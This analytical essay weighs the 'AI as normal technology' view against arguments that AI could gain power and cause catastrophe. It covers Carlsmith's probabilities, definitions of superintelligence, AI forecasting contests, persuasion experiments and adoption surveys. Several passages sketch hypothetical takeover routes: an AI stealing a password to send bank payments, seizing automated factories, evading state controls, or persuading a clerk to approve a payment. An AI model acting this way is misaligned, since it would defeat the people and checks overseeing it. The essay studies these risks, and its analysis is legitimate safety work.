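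A bank that uses an AI system to draft payment orders might give it permission to send them. The system might instead steal an employee's password and send them without permission. Or all banks might gradually hand their payments over to AI because it is faster and cheaper, until no one is left who can make them by hand. Requiring a second signature is a good safeguard in the first case. In the second, it works only if the system can't steal or fake that signature too, and in the third, the bank may drop the requirement to save money.

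Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI that takes power. The arrow in their diagram refers to AI systems "acquiring" power, which could include theft. The escaped agent, the paperclip maximizer and the deceptive system in their essay could all take power that nobody meant to give them. They answer that better cybersecurity and stronger critical infrastructure would protect against misaligned AI as well as human criminals. This answer is relevant because an AI trying to break into a bank faces many of the same obstacles as a human thief.

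Most of the detailed evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" concerns how slowly organizations adopt technology and hand over authority. A tool used in hospitals missed two thirds of sepsis cases, factories took decades to reorganize around electricity, and self-driving cars needed over twenty years of careful testing on real roads. These examples are good reasons to expect that people will be slow to grant AI power, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a capable system could take power, because it would not have to wait for organizations to hand over authority.

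In Carlsmith's account, a system might also rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. It could then accumulate a great deal of money and influence without stealing anything or being given authority over anything in particular.

Kulveit and colleagues are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on this point than the other proponents are, because in their account people grant AI nearly all of its power, one decision at a time. Testing each system before giving it more authority would not prevent this, since every system might pass.

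The power people grant AI also affects how much it can take. Carlsmith points out that a misaligned system could control automated factories, laboratories and power grids more easily than ones that need human workers. Automating a factory, even with a well-behaved system, therefore creates something a badly behaved system could seize. Slow diffusion would give some protection even against AI that takes power, because there would be less for it to take over.

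Institutional limits work against theft only if someone can enforce them. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that licensing, liability and sanctions depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, and that a superintelligence might evade them or manipulate people into helping it. This objection is weaker for less capable AI. AI agents have already broken into computer systems without authorization, but keeping control of a system while people try to remove the agent is much harder than breaking in.

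Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and dynamics of its own. This leaves a large gap in their account of the power people grant to AI, since control of weapons is among the most dangerous kinds they could grant.

### An illustration with Carlsmith's numbers

Changing one of Carlsmith's probabilities can show what happens to the proponents' argument if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions can keep capable AI from gaining immense power. The example below is not an estimate that Carlsmith or anyone else has made.

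The obvious premise to change is the fifth, on the permanent loss of power. Reducing its probability tenfold, from 40 to 4 percent, gives:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 4% × 95% ≈ 0.5%

Carlsmith's total also falls tenfold, from about 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. That is below the range of about 1 to 40 percent that he got when he tried low and high values for all his premises.

The adjustment leaves the first four premises unchanged. There is still a 52 percent chance that people can build these systems and have strong incentives to do so, and still a 14 percent chance that deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who accepted the whole adjustment might not be very worried about human extinction but could still want governments to do a great deal about AI.

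However, one can't really change premise 5 by itself. The 4 percent applies only after AI systems have caused a trillion dollars of damage, which would be evidence that institutional controls were not working well. To accept that figure, someone would need to believe that institutions that had just failed on this scale would still prevent the worst outcome 96 percent of the time.

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the connection. It assumes that Carlsmith's first three premises are true and that institutional controls are either strong or weak. If controls are strong, there is a 30 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage and, if that damage occurs, a 4 percent chance that people lose all power. If controls are weak, the damage is certain and the chance that people lose all power is 50 percent. The table shows how the results change when a reader who thought strong and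 weak controls equally likely becomes 90 percent confident that they are strong.

| | 50% confident of strong controls | 90% confident of strong controls |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 4: a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 37% |
| Premise 5: permanent loss of power, given that damage | 39% | 16% |
| Total for all six premises | 5.1% | 1.2% |

The first column is very close to Carlsmith's own numbers. In the second, the reader's new confidence lowers the probability of both premises, and the total falls about fourfold. Premise 5 stays above 4 percent because the damage lowers the reader's probability that controls are strong from 90 percent to 73 percent. Premise 3 should probably fall too, since strong controls would make it easier to deploy systems that never seek power, but the model leaves this out.

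Carlsmith himself warns about this kind of mistake. He says it can be hard to imagine properly what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, so people may treat the premises as less connected than they are. He also wrote a version of the argument with only three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent, and the total again came to about 5 percent. The last premise in that version covers everything from the first harm to the final catastrophe. Reducing its probability tenfold also brings the total to about 0.5 percent, but the 14 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster no longer appears. The restatement is similarly short, and it can also hide the implied chance of such a disaster.

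### A two-premise argument about power

Philosophers who take the risk seriously have also written very short versions of the argument. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, use only two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Like the restatement, this argument is about power and does not mention superintelligence. It also leaves out agency, incentives and speed. So Narayanan and Kapoor do not misrepresent the proponents merely by being brief or by using the word "power".

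Cappelen and colleagues use the two premises to classify "survival stories", the ways humanity might survive because one of the premises is false. *AI Survival Stories*, The Prompt Index's summary of their paper, lists four. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, people prevent this by banning the research. In the alignment story, AI becomes extremely powerful but has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, people detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity.

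The paper compares these stories to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and humanity is destroyed only if the danger passes through all four. If each slice had a 50 percent chance of stopping the danger, given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance of destruction would be about 6 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance, it would be about 41 percent. Several unreliable defenses can therefore give a fair amount of protection together, as Narayanan and Kapoor also believe, but the amount depends heavily on how unreliable they are.

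The normal-technology view doesn't fit well into any of the four stories. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI has to become extremely powerful, so they reject the first premise. But they expect capabilities to keep growing, which rules out a technical plateau, and they oppose restricting AI to a few developers, let alone banning the research. They think people can have very capable AI while keeping it out of very powerful positions. Oversight is the closest story, but Cappelen and colleagues count it as a way to survive after AI has become extremely powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor want oversight to work before then, when it would presumably be easier.

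The two papers also begin from opposite assumptions. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to the proponents' paper, describes that paper as reversing the usual way of thinking about the subject. In the proponents' approach, a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what could prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless there is specific evidence that it won't. When the evidence is weak, each side can reasonably think that the other has the burden of proof.

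Responding to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter vastly more powerful AIs, and add that they are considering the chance of a failure over thousands of years. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the first point, since it is a reason to stop AI from becoming that powerful. The second is harder for them because, if capable AI is here to stay, institutions will have to keep it from gaining too much power for as long as it exists, and Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions cover only the foreseeable future.

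## Whether superintelligence is a coherent concept, and whether the argument needs it

Narayanan and Kapoor raise three objections to superintelligence, which they don't always keep separate. They say the word has no clear meaning, because intelligence has no single scale. They doubt that AI can become much better than people who have AI to help them. And they say intelligence is irrelevant, because AI's effects depend on power. A good definition would answer the objection about meaning, but it would not show that anyone can build a superintelligent system. That requires evidence about what AI systems can do. Whether intelligence is relevant depends on whether being better at something helps an AI system get power.

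These three claims are hard to hold at once. Someone who predicts that AI won't greatly outperform people assisted by AI must have some idea of what outperforming them would look like, and that idea is already a rough definition of superintelligence.

### Intelligence as a single scale

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that humanity's growing power must have come from knowledge and tools, since human biology has hardly changed. They add that people can "subsume other intelligences" into their own, and conclude that human intelligence has no definite place on a scale.

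Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the history, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they want. Something that stayed the same over a period can't explain what changed during it, but it may still matter a great deal. If everyone in a town drives the same car, differences in their journey times come from the roads, but a faster car would still help. Chimpanzees had as much time as humans but didn't develop similar technology, and their brains are presumably part of the reason.

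The best-known reply to the complaint that "superintelligence" has no clear meaning is a parody. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, April 1, 2017) gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and any machine will beat people on some of these measures and lose on others. Another is that humans have no maximum size, since they can stand on chairs, put on thick sweaters or climb on one another's shoulders.

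The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used the joke to make a serious argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. The paper grants that comparisons are unclear when two things are close. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, or whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person. But a jumbo jet is larger than a person, and Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. The paper argues that if the world had only ever contained tree shrews and Mozart was due in a few years, the most useful thing to say about him would be that he will be more intelligent than they are.

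This seems to me a good answer to the complaint about meaning, and it can be stated without a scale. If one system does better than another on every task in a long list, it ranks higher however much weight we give to chemistry or chess. Bostrom's definition comes close to this, since it requires much better performance than humans in virtually all domains of interest. The word "virtually" is necessary because a less intelligent creature can still be better at something, as a tree shrew probably has a better sense of smell than a person. The definition leaves many pairs unranked, including people and today's AI systems, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

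A single scale does exist on paper, too. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007, and both are among the writers of a long Google DeepMind paper on what might follow human-level AI. There, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use the Legg-Hutter score as background for their own definitions. The score averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate, and gives simple tasks more weight:

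score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × the agent's expected result on the task

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. A task that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one in a million.

This definition is exact, so the claim that nobody has defined intelligence is false. But it can't be used to measure intelligence, because no procedure can calculate K for every task, and Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. The weights also depend on someone's choice. An agent could earn a respectable score from abstract puzzles and still be incompetent at hospital work, or it could be very good at breaking into banks despite a poor overall score.

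### AI compared with people who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI with AI-assisted people is a better objection than the one about scales. If a new system is very good at finding flaws in software, the people defending the software can use such systems too.

The parody's fifth proof is that no machine could ever be larger than the same machine and a human together. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point with a person standing on top of a train. The claim is true whatever the machine is like. In the same way, a person with an AI system can always do at least as well as the system alone, by doing whatever it recommends. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay admits that in chess a human partner can now hardly do better than defer to the program, but a person who only copies the program's moves has not kept up with it in any way that matters.

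But the parody doesn't answer one version of the objection. It puts the person and the machine on the same side, whereas in the proponents' arguments the worrying AI system is working against people. The fair comparison is therefore between that system and people using *other* AI that they can trust. Suppose that the bank from the earlier sections has an AI system that tries to send itself money. The bank needs staff, locks and monitoring software that together can stop this system, but it doesn't need the cleverest system in the world. Whether its defenses are good enough is an open question, which neither the parody nor the jumbo jet helps to answer.

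Two essays from 2022 make this more useful version of the point. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggested that AI agents may not be radically superior to people working with AI tools that have no goals of their own. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, argued that AI's biggest advantages are in short tasks with quick, clear feedback. If so, human leaders with good tools for those tasks could hold their own against an AI that did its own long-range planning. The parody doesn't apply to either version, because the AI that people use differs in kind from the AI they compete with.

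Barak and Edelman's version depends on how AI handles long tasks, which has changed a good deal since 2022. Genewein and colleagues list, among other feats, the translation of a 500,000-line program from one language to another in under two weeks. That task is long, but it has unusually clear feedback, since the new program can be checked against the old one. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could run a company or a conspiracy for several years.

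The comparison can also fail because of trust or speed rather than skill. If the only AI good enough to monitor a suspect system is another copy of it, or a closely related model from the same developer, the bank may not be able to trust that AI either. A bank that has a clerk read each warning before it responds is also slower than a system that acts without human review.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow but think it rarely matters. In the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole system. But speed is only one of the advantages over brains that Genewein and colleagues list for digital systems. Developers can also copy a system and everything it has learned, and identical copies can share what each learns. Karnofsky's argument about numbers depends on this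 copying. Defenders get some of the same benefit because they can copy their own systems, but running a thousand copies of the bank's monitor doesn't give the bank any more clerks to read the warnings.

### Definitions that compare AI with organizations

Genewein and colleagues deal with the objection by building it into their definition. They use "AGI" for a system that performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that beats large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything people do.

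They then raise a problem that matches Narayanan and Kapoor's point almost word for word. Better technology makes people more capable, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and having it do the task. To rule this out, the paper compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. The superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

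This definition is vague in places but clearly not meaningless. A system that cured a disease in one year, after a field of 30,000 researchers had failed to in ten, would meet it for that task. The definition is more demanding than those that compare an AI only with individual experts.

Fixing the date answers the objection about meaning but not the one about people who use AI. A system could easily outperform an organization from 2010 and still fall far short of one from 2035. For Narayanan and Kapoor, only the later organization matters, because it will have to keep the system under control.

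Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, which addresses the objection directly. Under this definition, a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. Chess programs have roughly reached that point in chess. The definition is compatible with the point that people plus AI can never do worse than AI alone, because it depends on whether the people add anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep adding something at most tasks, a prediction that researchers could test task by task.

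The paper prefers its definition with the fixed date. The obsolescence standard may be much harder to reach, and its name could wrongly suggest that people would have nothing left to do, when they would still have to decide which results were worth having. I also think the obsolescence standard doesn't quite measure what matters for the argument about control. It measures how much people contribute to a system that is helping them, but a guard who adds nothing to a system's research may still be able to switch it off.

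### What the argument about danger needs

A hostile AI could steal money from a bank without being better than people at everything. It would only have to get past the bank's security or persuade the person whose second signature is required. Carlsmith and others whose arguments do without superintelligence need only claim that AI will become better at a few tasks than the people and software that stand in its way. The arguments of Bostrom, and of Yudkowsky and Soares, depend on a much broader claim.

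The same example also counters the objection that intelligence is irrelevant. A highly intelligent system is harmless as long as it has no access to anything, but being more capable than the guard is one way to gain access.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far surpass people, as it did in chess, at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think other tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the world is partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

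Some forecasting error is irreducible. The Brier score measures error as the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning an election. A forecast of 70 percent will score 0.21 on average, and nobody can expect to do better. A forecast of 60 percent will average 0.22, which is only slightly worse.

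But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that careful reading of local news could sort such elections into two equal groups, one where the candidate wins 90 percent of the time and one where the candidate wins 50 percent of the time. A forecaster who read the news would average 0.17. Part of the error that looked irreducible came from not having read the local news, which AI systems can do very quickly.

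The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It points out that human forecasting has kept improving. In 1980 the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. Then Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accuracy, and later the forecasting platform Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. The AI Futures Project compares placing the limit at today's record to learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light. It adds that evolution had no particular reason to make people as accurate at forecasting as possible.

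I find this convincing as an argument against a ceiling at the human level. It is weaker than it looks as a reply to the point about people who use AI, because most of its examples are of people who improved by finding better methods and tools, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor say human ability works. The AI Futures Project also concedes that forecasting was a well-chosen example, where there may not be much room left for improvement.

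### Forecasting

In February 2026, human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems. Metaculus (2026) announced a running comparison of the two and projected that AI would pass the platform's general community by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027.

The gap closed faster than that suggests. In a tournament that ran from January to April, Metaculus set a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, on 99 questions about events in the following months. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. On a scale where zero means that the teams did equally well, the bots scored −1.25 (95 percent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the previous such contest, in the second quarter of 2025. The professionals still won narrowly, but the difference could easily have been luck. They did better on 64 percent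 of the questions, but the bots nearly matched their overall performance by winning some of the others by wide margins.

The professionals did better individually, with nine of the ten beating every bot. Metaculus considers the team contest a more rigorous comparison, since rankings of many individuals depend more on luck.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one man in Texas built the winner, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The article cautions that the cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. It also notes that the cup covers only about four months, so the result is little evidence of how well AI can forecast questions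 that take years to settle.

The strongest claim comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported in July that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own test. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as armed conflicts and share prices. The answers don't exist yet when the AI systems make their forecasts, so the test avoids the main weakness of many earlier claims, which relied on tests about events that had already happened. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* questions those claims because information about the outcome can leak into the system's research.

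Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, replied within weeks. *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in the comparison made their forecasts in 2024, so steadily improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed set of human forecasts. The objection is fair, because the institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on newer questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable as time passes.

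There is also some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a limit. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of 527 human and AI forecasters had improved on that price, and found that none reliably had, after allowing for the number of tests. An AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. We would expect these results if both had reached the limit of what anyone can know, but also if beating a good price is hard to prove with the number of questions available.

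Stories of large trading profits are weak evidence to the contrary, because prediction markets have many traders and people write articles about the ones who got rich. One developer, for example, reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was saying that AI matches or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. Researchers told its author that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how that party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more to anyone making plans, whether a government or an AI system making its own.

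The prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly. AI now roughly matches trained humans without clearly beating them, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that it would not "meaningfully" outperform them. Their prediction was also about geopolitical events, while the contests include many questions about things like oil prices and car deliveries. If there is a limit just above the best humans, AI's progress should level off about now, so the next year or two of tournaments will be a much better test than the last year or two.

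Even if accuracy levels off, AI forecasts are much cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company offers them in ten minutes for a few dollars. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a human forecaster who works with an AI company says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. People can buy the cheap forecasts too. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for superforecasters working with AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor care most about how such teams compare with AI alone. None of these contests tests that comparison cleanly, because many of the human entrants were already using AI for research.

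### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, UK participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a persuader. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

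The experimenters made an effort to find good opponents for the AI and paid them well, with prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the shift each group produced compared with the control group, in points out of 100.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
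| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | Two four-hour sessions with a tool based on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. Once the analysis allowed for chance, no individual layperson or debater was estimated to be above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

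The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. Claims seemed to persuade whether or not they were true, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones.

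One could read this in Narayanan and Kapoor's favor, since it suggests that the AI argues no better per word than a good debater. They had said it wasn't clear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience. But they had also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and here speed and volume seem to account for nearly all of the AI's advantage. An AI trying to persuade someone would have no reason to limit either.

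But their prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing this. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

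Giving 21 pence to charity is against the donor's interest in the narrowest sense, because it leaves them with less money. But many people want to help children and are pleased to have done so, and a persuader who reminds them of this has arguably helped them do what they wanted. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same argument in 2025, before the 21 pence result, about a test in which an AI tried to get people to give up a £20 bonus. They objected that people often donate voluntarily, so the test showed little about dangerous requests.

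I think they are right that the donation experiment doesn't refute their prediction, which remains untested. Persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading a bank clerk to approve a payment that will get him fired. The clerk has a lot to lose, knows that people may try to trick him, and can ask a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation low-stakes and say that results may differ when more is at risk. A better test would be to give people a substantial sum, warn them that someone will try to talk them out of it, and see whether an AI succeeds more often than a skilled con artist.

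But the experiments do weaken the reason for the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to have no great advantage because they thought people were already about as persuasive as anyone could be. On political opinions, the AI was about one and a half times as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. AI can therefore be more persuasive than people on some subjects, and it would be slightly odd if that stopped being true exactly where persuasion becomes dangerous.

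The effects largely faded. When the experimenters contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they did with it. This is reassuring about elections, where a campaign needs people to stay persuaded until they vote, but less so about the clerk, who only needs to stay persuaded until he approves the payment.

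The experiments also leave out the comparison with people who use AI. To get a clean result, the experimenters disabled copying and pasting so that no human persuader could borrow an AI's words. With an AI to write their messages, the canvassers would presumably have done about as well as the AI did. But if the worry is that an AI will talk its way past a guard, how well the guard resists matters much more than whether another persuader could have done the same. Participants in these studies had nobody to help them check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. A clerk with a trustworthy AI assistant might do much better, and an experiment with such a clerk would test Narayanan and Kapoor's view more fairly than any of the four did.

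## Whether slow diffusion keeps capable AI from gaining power

A system that can talk a bank clerk into approving a payment is only dangerous to the bank if it can reach the clerk. People chose to give AI systems most of the access they have today, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to keep giving it slowly. They developed this argument to explain why AI's economic effects will take decades. If it also applies to dangerous kinds of access, slow diffusion would help block the step from capability to power, which is the first arrow in their diagram.

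### Why organizations adopt AI slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with uses of AI in which mistakes can do serious harm. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 cases of organizations using machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. They found that most of these organizations rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and that none use transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation in which it will be used.

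The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is a tool that Epic, a hospital records software company, made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. This input predicts sepsis well in old records because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the test scores partly measured the doctors' own diagnoses. But hospitals want the warning earlier, before a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes antibiotics.

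Narayanan and Kapoor expect hidden flaws like this, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, to keep adoption slow wherever errors are serious. The sepsis case only partly supports this, because some hospitals adopted the tool too early. Their doctors were already receiving its false alarms when its failures were discovered.

Organizations also depend on tacit knowledge, things people know but never write down. The staff who schedule a hospital's operating rooms may know that one surgeon always runs late and that another won't work with a certain anesthetist. A model can't learn this from documents, so it has to do the job, make mistakes and learn from corrections. Narayanan and Kapoor think this learning has to happen separately in each industry, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organization, partly because organizations don't want to share sensitive data. Developers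 release a product and improve it based on what users find wrong, and people then trust it with a little more.

This loop can be very fast where errors do no harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data. It took them over two decades because each round of driving could safely be only a little more ambitious than the last.

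Even a technology that works well may take a long time to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul A. David found that electric dynamos hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to learn how to do all of this by experiment.

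David's 40 years is the delay before factories benefited from electricity, which is longer than the delay before they installed it. The delay before installation matters more for the argument about danger, because a company can give an AI system access to its accounts years before that access makes the company any more productive.

In *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to artificial general intelligence. They wrote that businesses and governments would have no reason to act if a company announced that it had built AGI, because the effects would still depend on new products, training, reorganization and law. They also denied that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world. They wrote that Chinese companies' models were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and that the real American advantage was in cloud computing, digitization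 and workforce training, where China was well behind.

The same piece discusses a definition of "powerful AI" that mixes up capability and power. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had defined the term partly by skills, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, and partly by things people would have to let the system do, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can refuse to let a system order materials, however good it becomes at proving theorems.

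This reply doesn't depend on diffusion, since good controls could make even very fast adoption safe.

### The most eager adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the most cautious organizations, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. It grants that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis. But it cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its members, a doctor near San Francisco, says the figure feels right. No hospital had to sign a contract or train anyone, because people can use a general chatbot in almost any job without their employer's help, and sometimes against its rules.

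Narayanan and Kapoor complain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. A majority of doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The difference between 12 and 76 percent presumably comes from different questions and samples. Neither figure measures how often doctors let AI decide, and a doctor who reads a chatbot's suggestion and then writes the prescription still holds the power to prescribe.

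The AI Futures Project makes a better point, that hours of use are a poor guide to AI's importance. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on other countries. The government denied it. Four popular AI models recommended much the same method as the administration's when people asked how to calculate a tariff policy. If a staffer did get the method from a chatbot, a single conversation affected trade with much of the world but would not have noticeably changed the results of a survey of working hours.

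In *AI 2027*, the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and militaries. To show that these groups are already adopting AI, the AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario.

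These figures are weak evidence about power, since the employees may mostly be drafting emails and a contract shows only that a purchase was made. But the AI Futures Project has picked the right organizations to watch, and one can't learn much about them by studying hospitals and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor offer no evidence about militaries because their Knight First Amendment Institute essay excludes military AI.

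Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan reached the same disagreement in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra told Narayanan that he was asking when AI will have replaced people in every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, while she was asking when some use of AI will first have explosive consequences. She said the answer to her question depended on the least cautious adopters, especially people with harmful aims who ignore regulation.

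A simple calculation shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose that each of 100 organizations has a 2 percent chance per year of giving an AI system dangerous authority, independently of the others. The average organization will take 50 years to do it. But the chance that at least one of them does it in the first year is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This is a reason to worry about catastrophe only if one organization's mistake could cause one. A hospital that gives a bad system too much authority can kill patients but can't endanger humanity. A military that did the same might endanger humanity, and so might an AI company that can run millions of copies of its newest system.

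Cotra worries most about AI companies that use their systems almost entirely to speed up their own research, and release just enough products to keep investors interested. People outside would see little change for some years and then a lot all at once. Narayanan agreed that this was a key point of disagreement, and predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies. He also doubted that companies could get very far this way, because AI systems have to learn many things through use.

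### What the adoption figures measure

People on both sides cite surveys of AI use, but the surveys count very different things. Narayanan and Kapoor took their figures for August 2024 from an ongoing survey of working-age Americans by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reports a later round, and was followed by *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. The writer Dror Poleg tracks the survey's newest results. The Census Bureau surveys businesses instead of workers, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives its findings up to May 2026.

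| What the survey counts | Result | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 40% | August 2024 | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 54.6% | 2025 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 27% | Late 2024 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | Nearly 40% | Second quarter of 2026 | Poleg |
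| Share of work hours that involve it | 0.5–3.5% | August 2024 | Knight First Amendment Institute |
| Businesses that use AI | 17–20% | December 2025 to May 2026 | Digital Watch |
| Businesses with at least 250 employees that use AI | About 37% | December 2025 to May 2026 | Digital Watch |

In late 2024, only 10 percent of workers used generative AI every workday. In the St. Louis Fed's series, the share of work hours that involve AI and the time AI saves have both risen steadily since then. Poleg describes both increases as slow and warns that the time savings are workers' own estimates.

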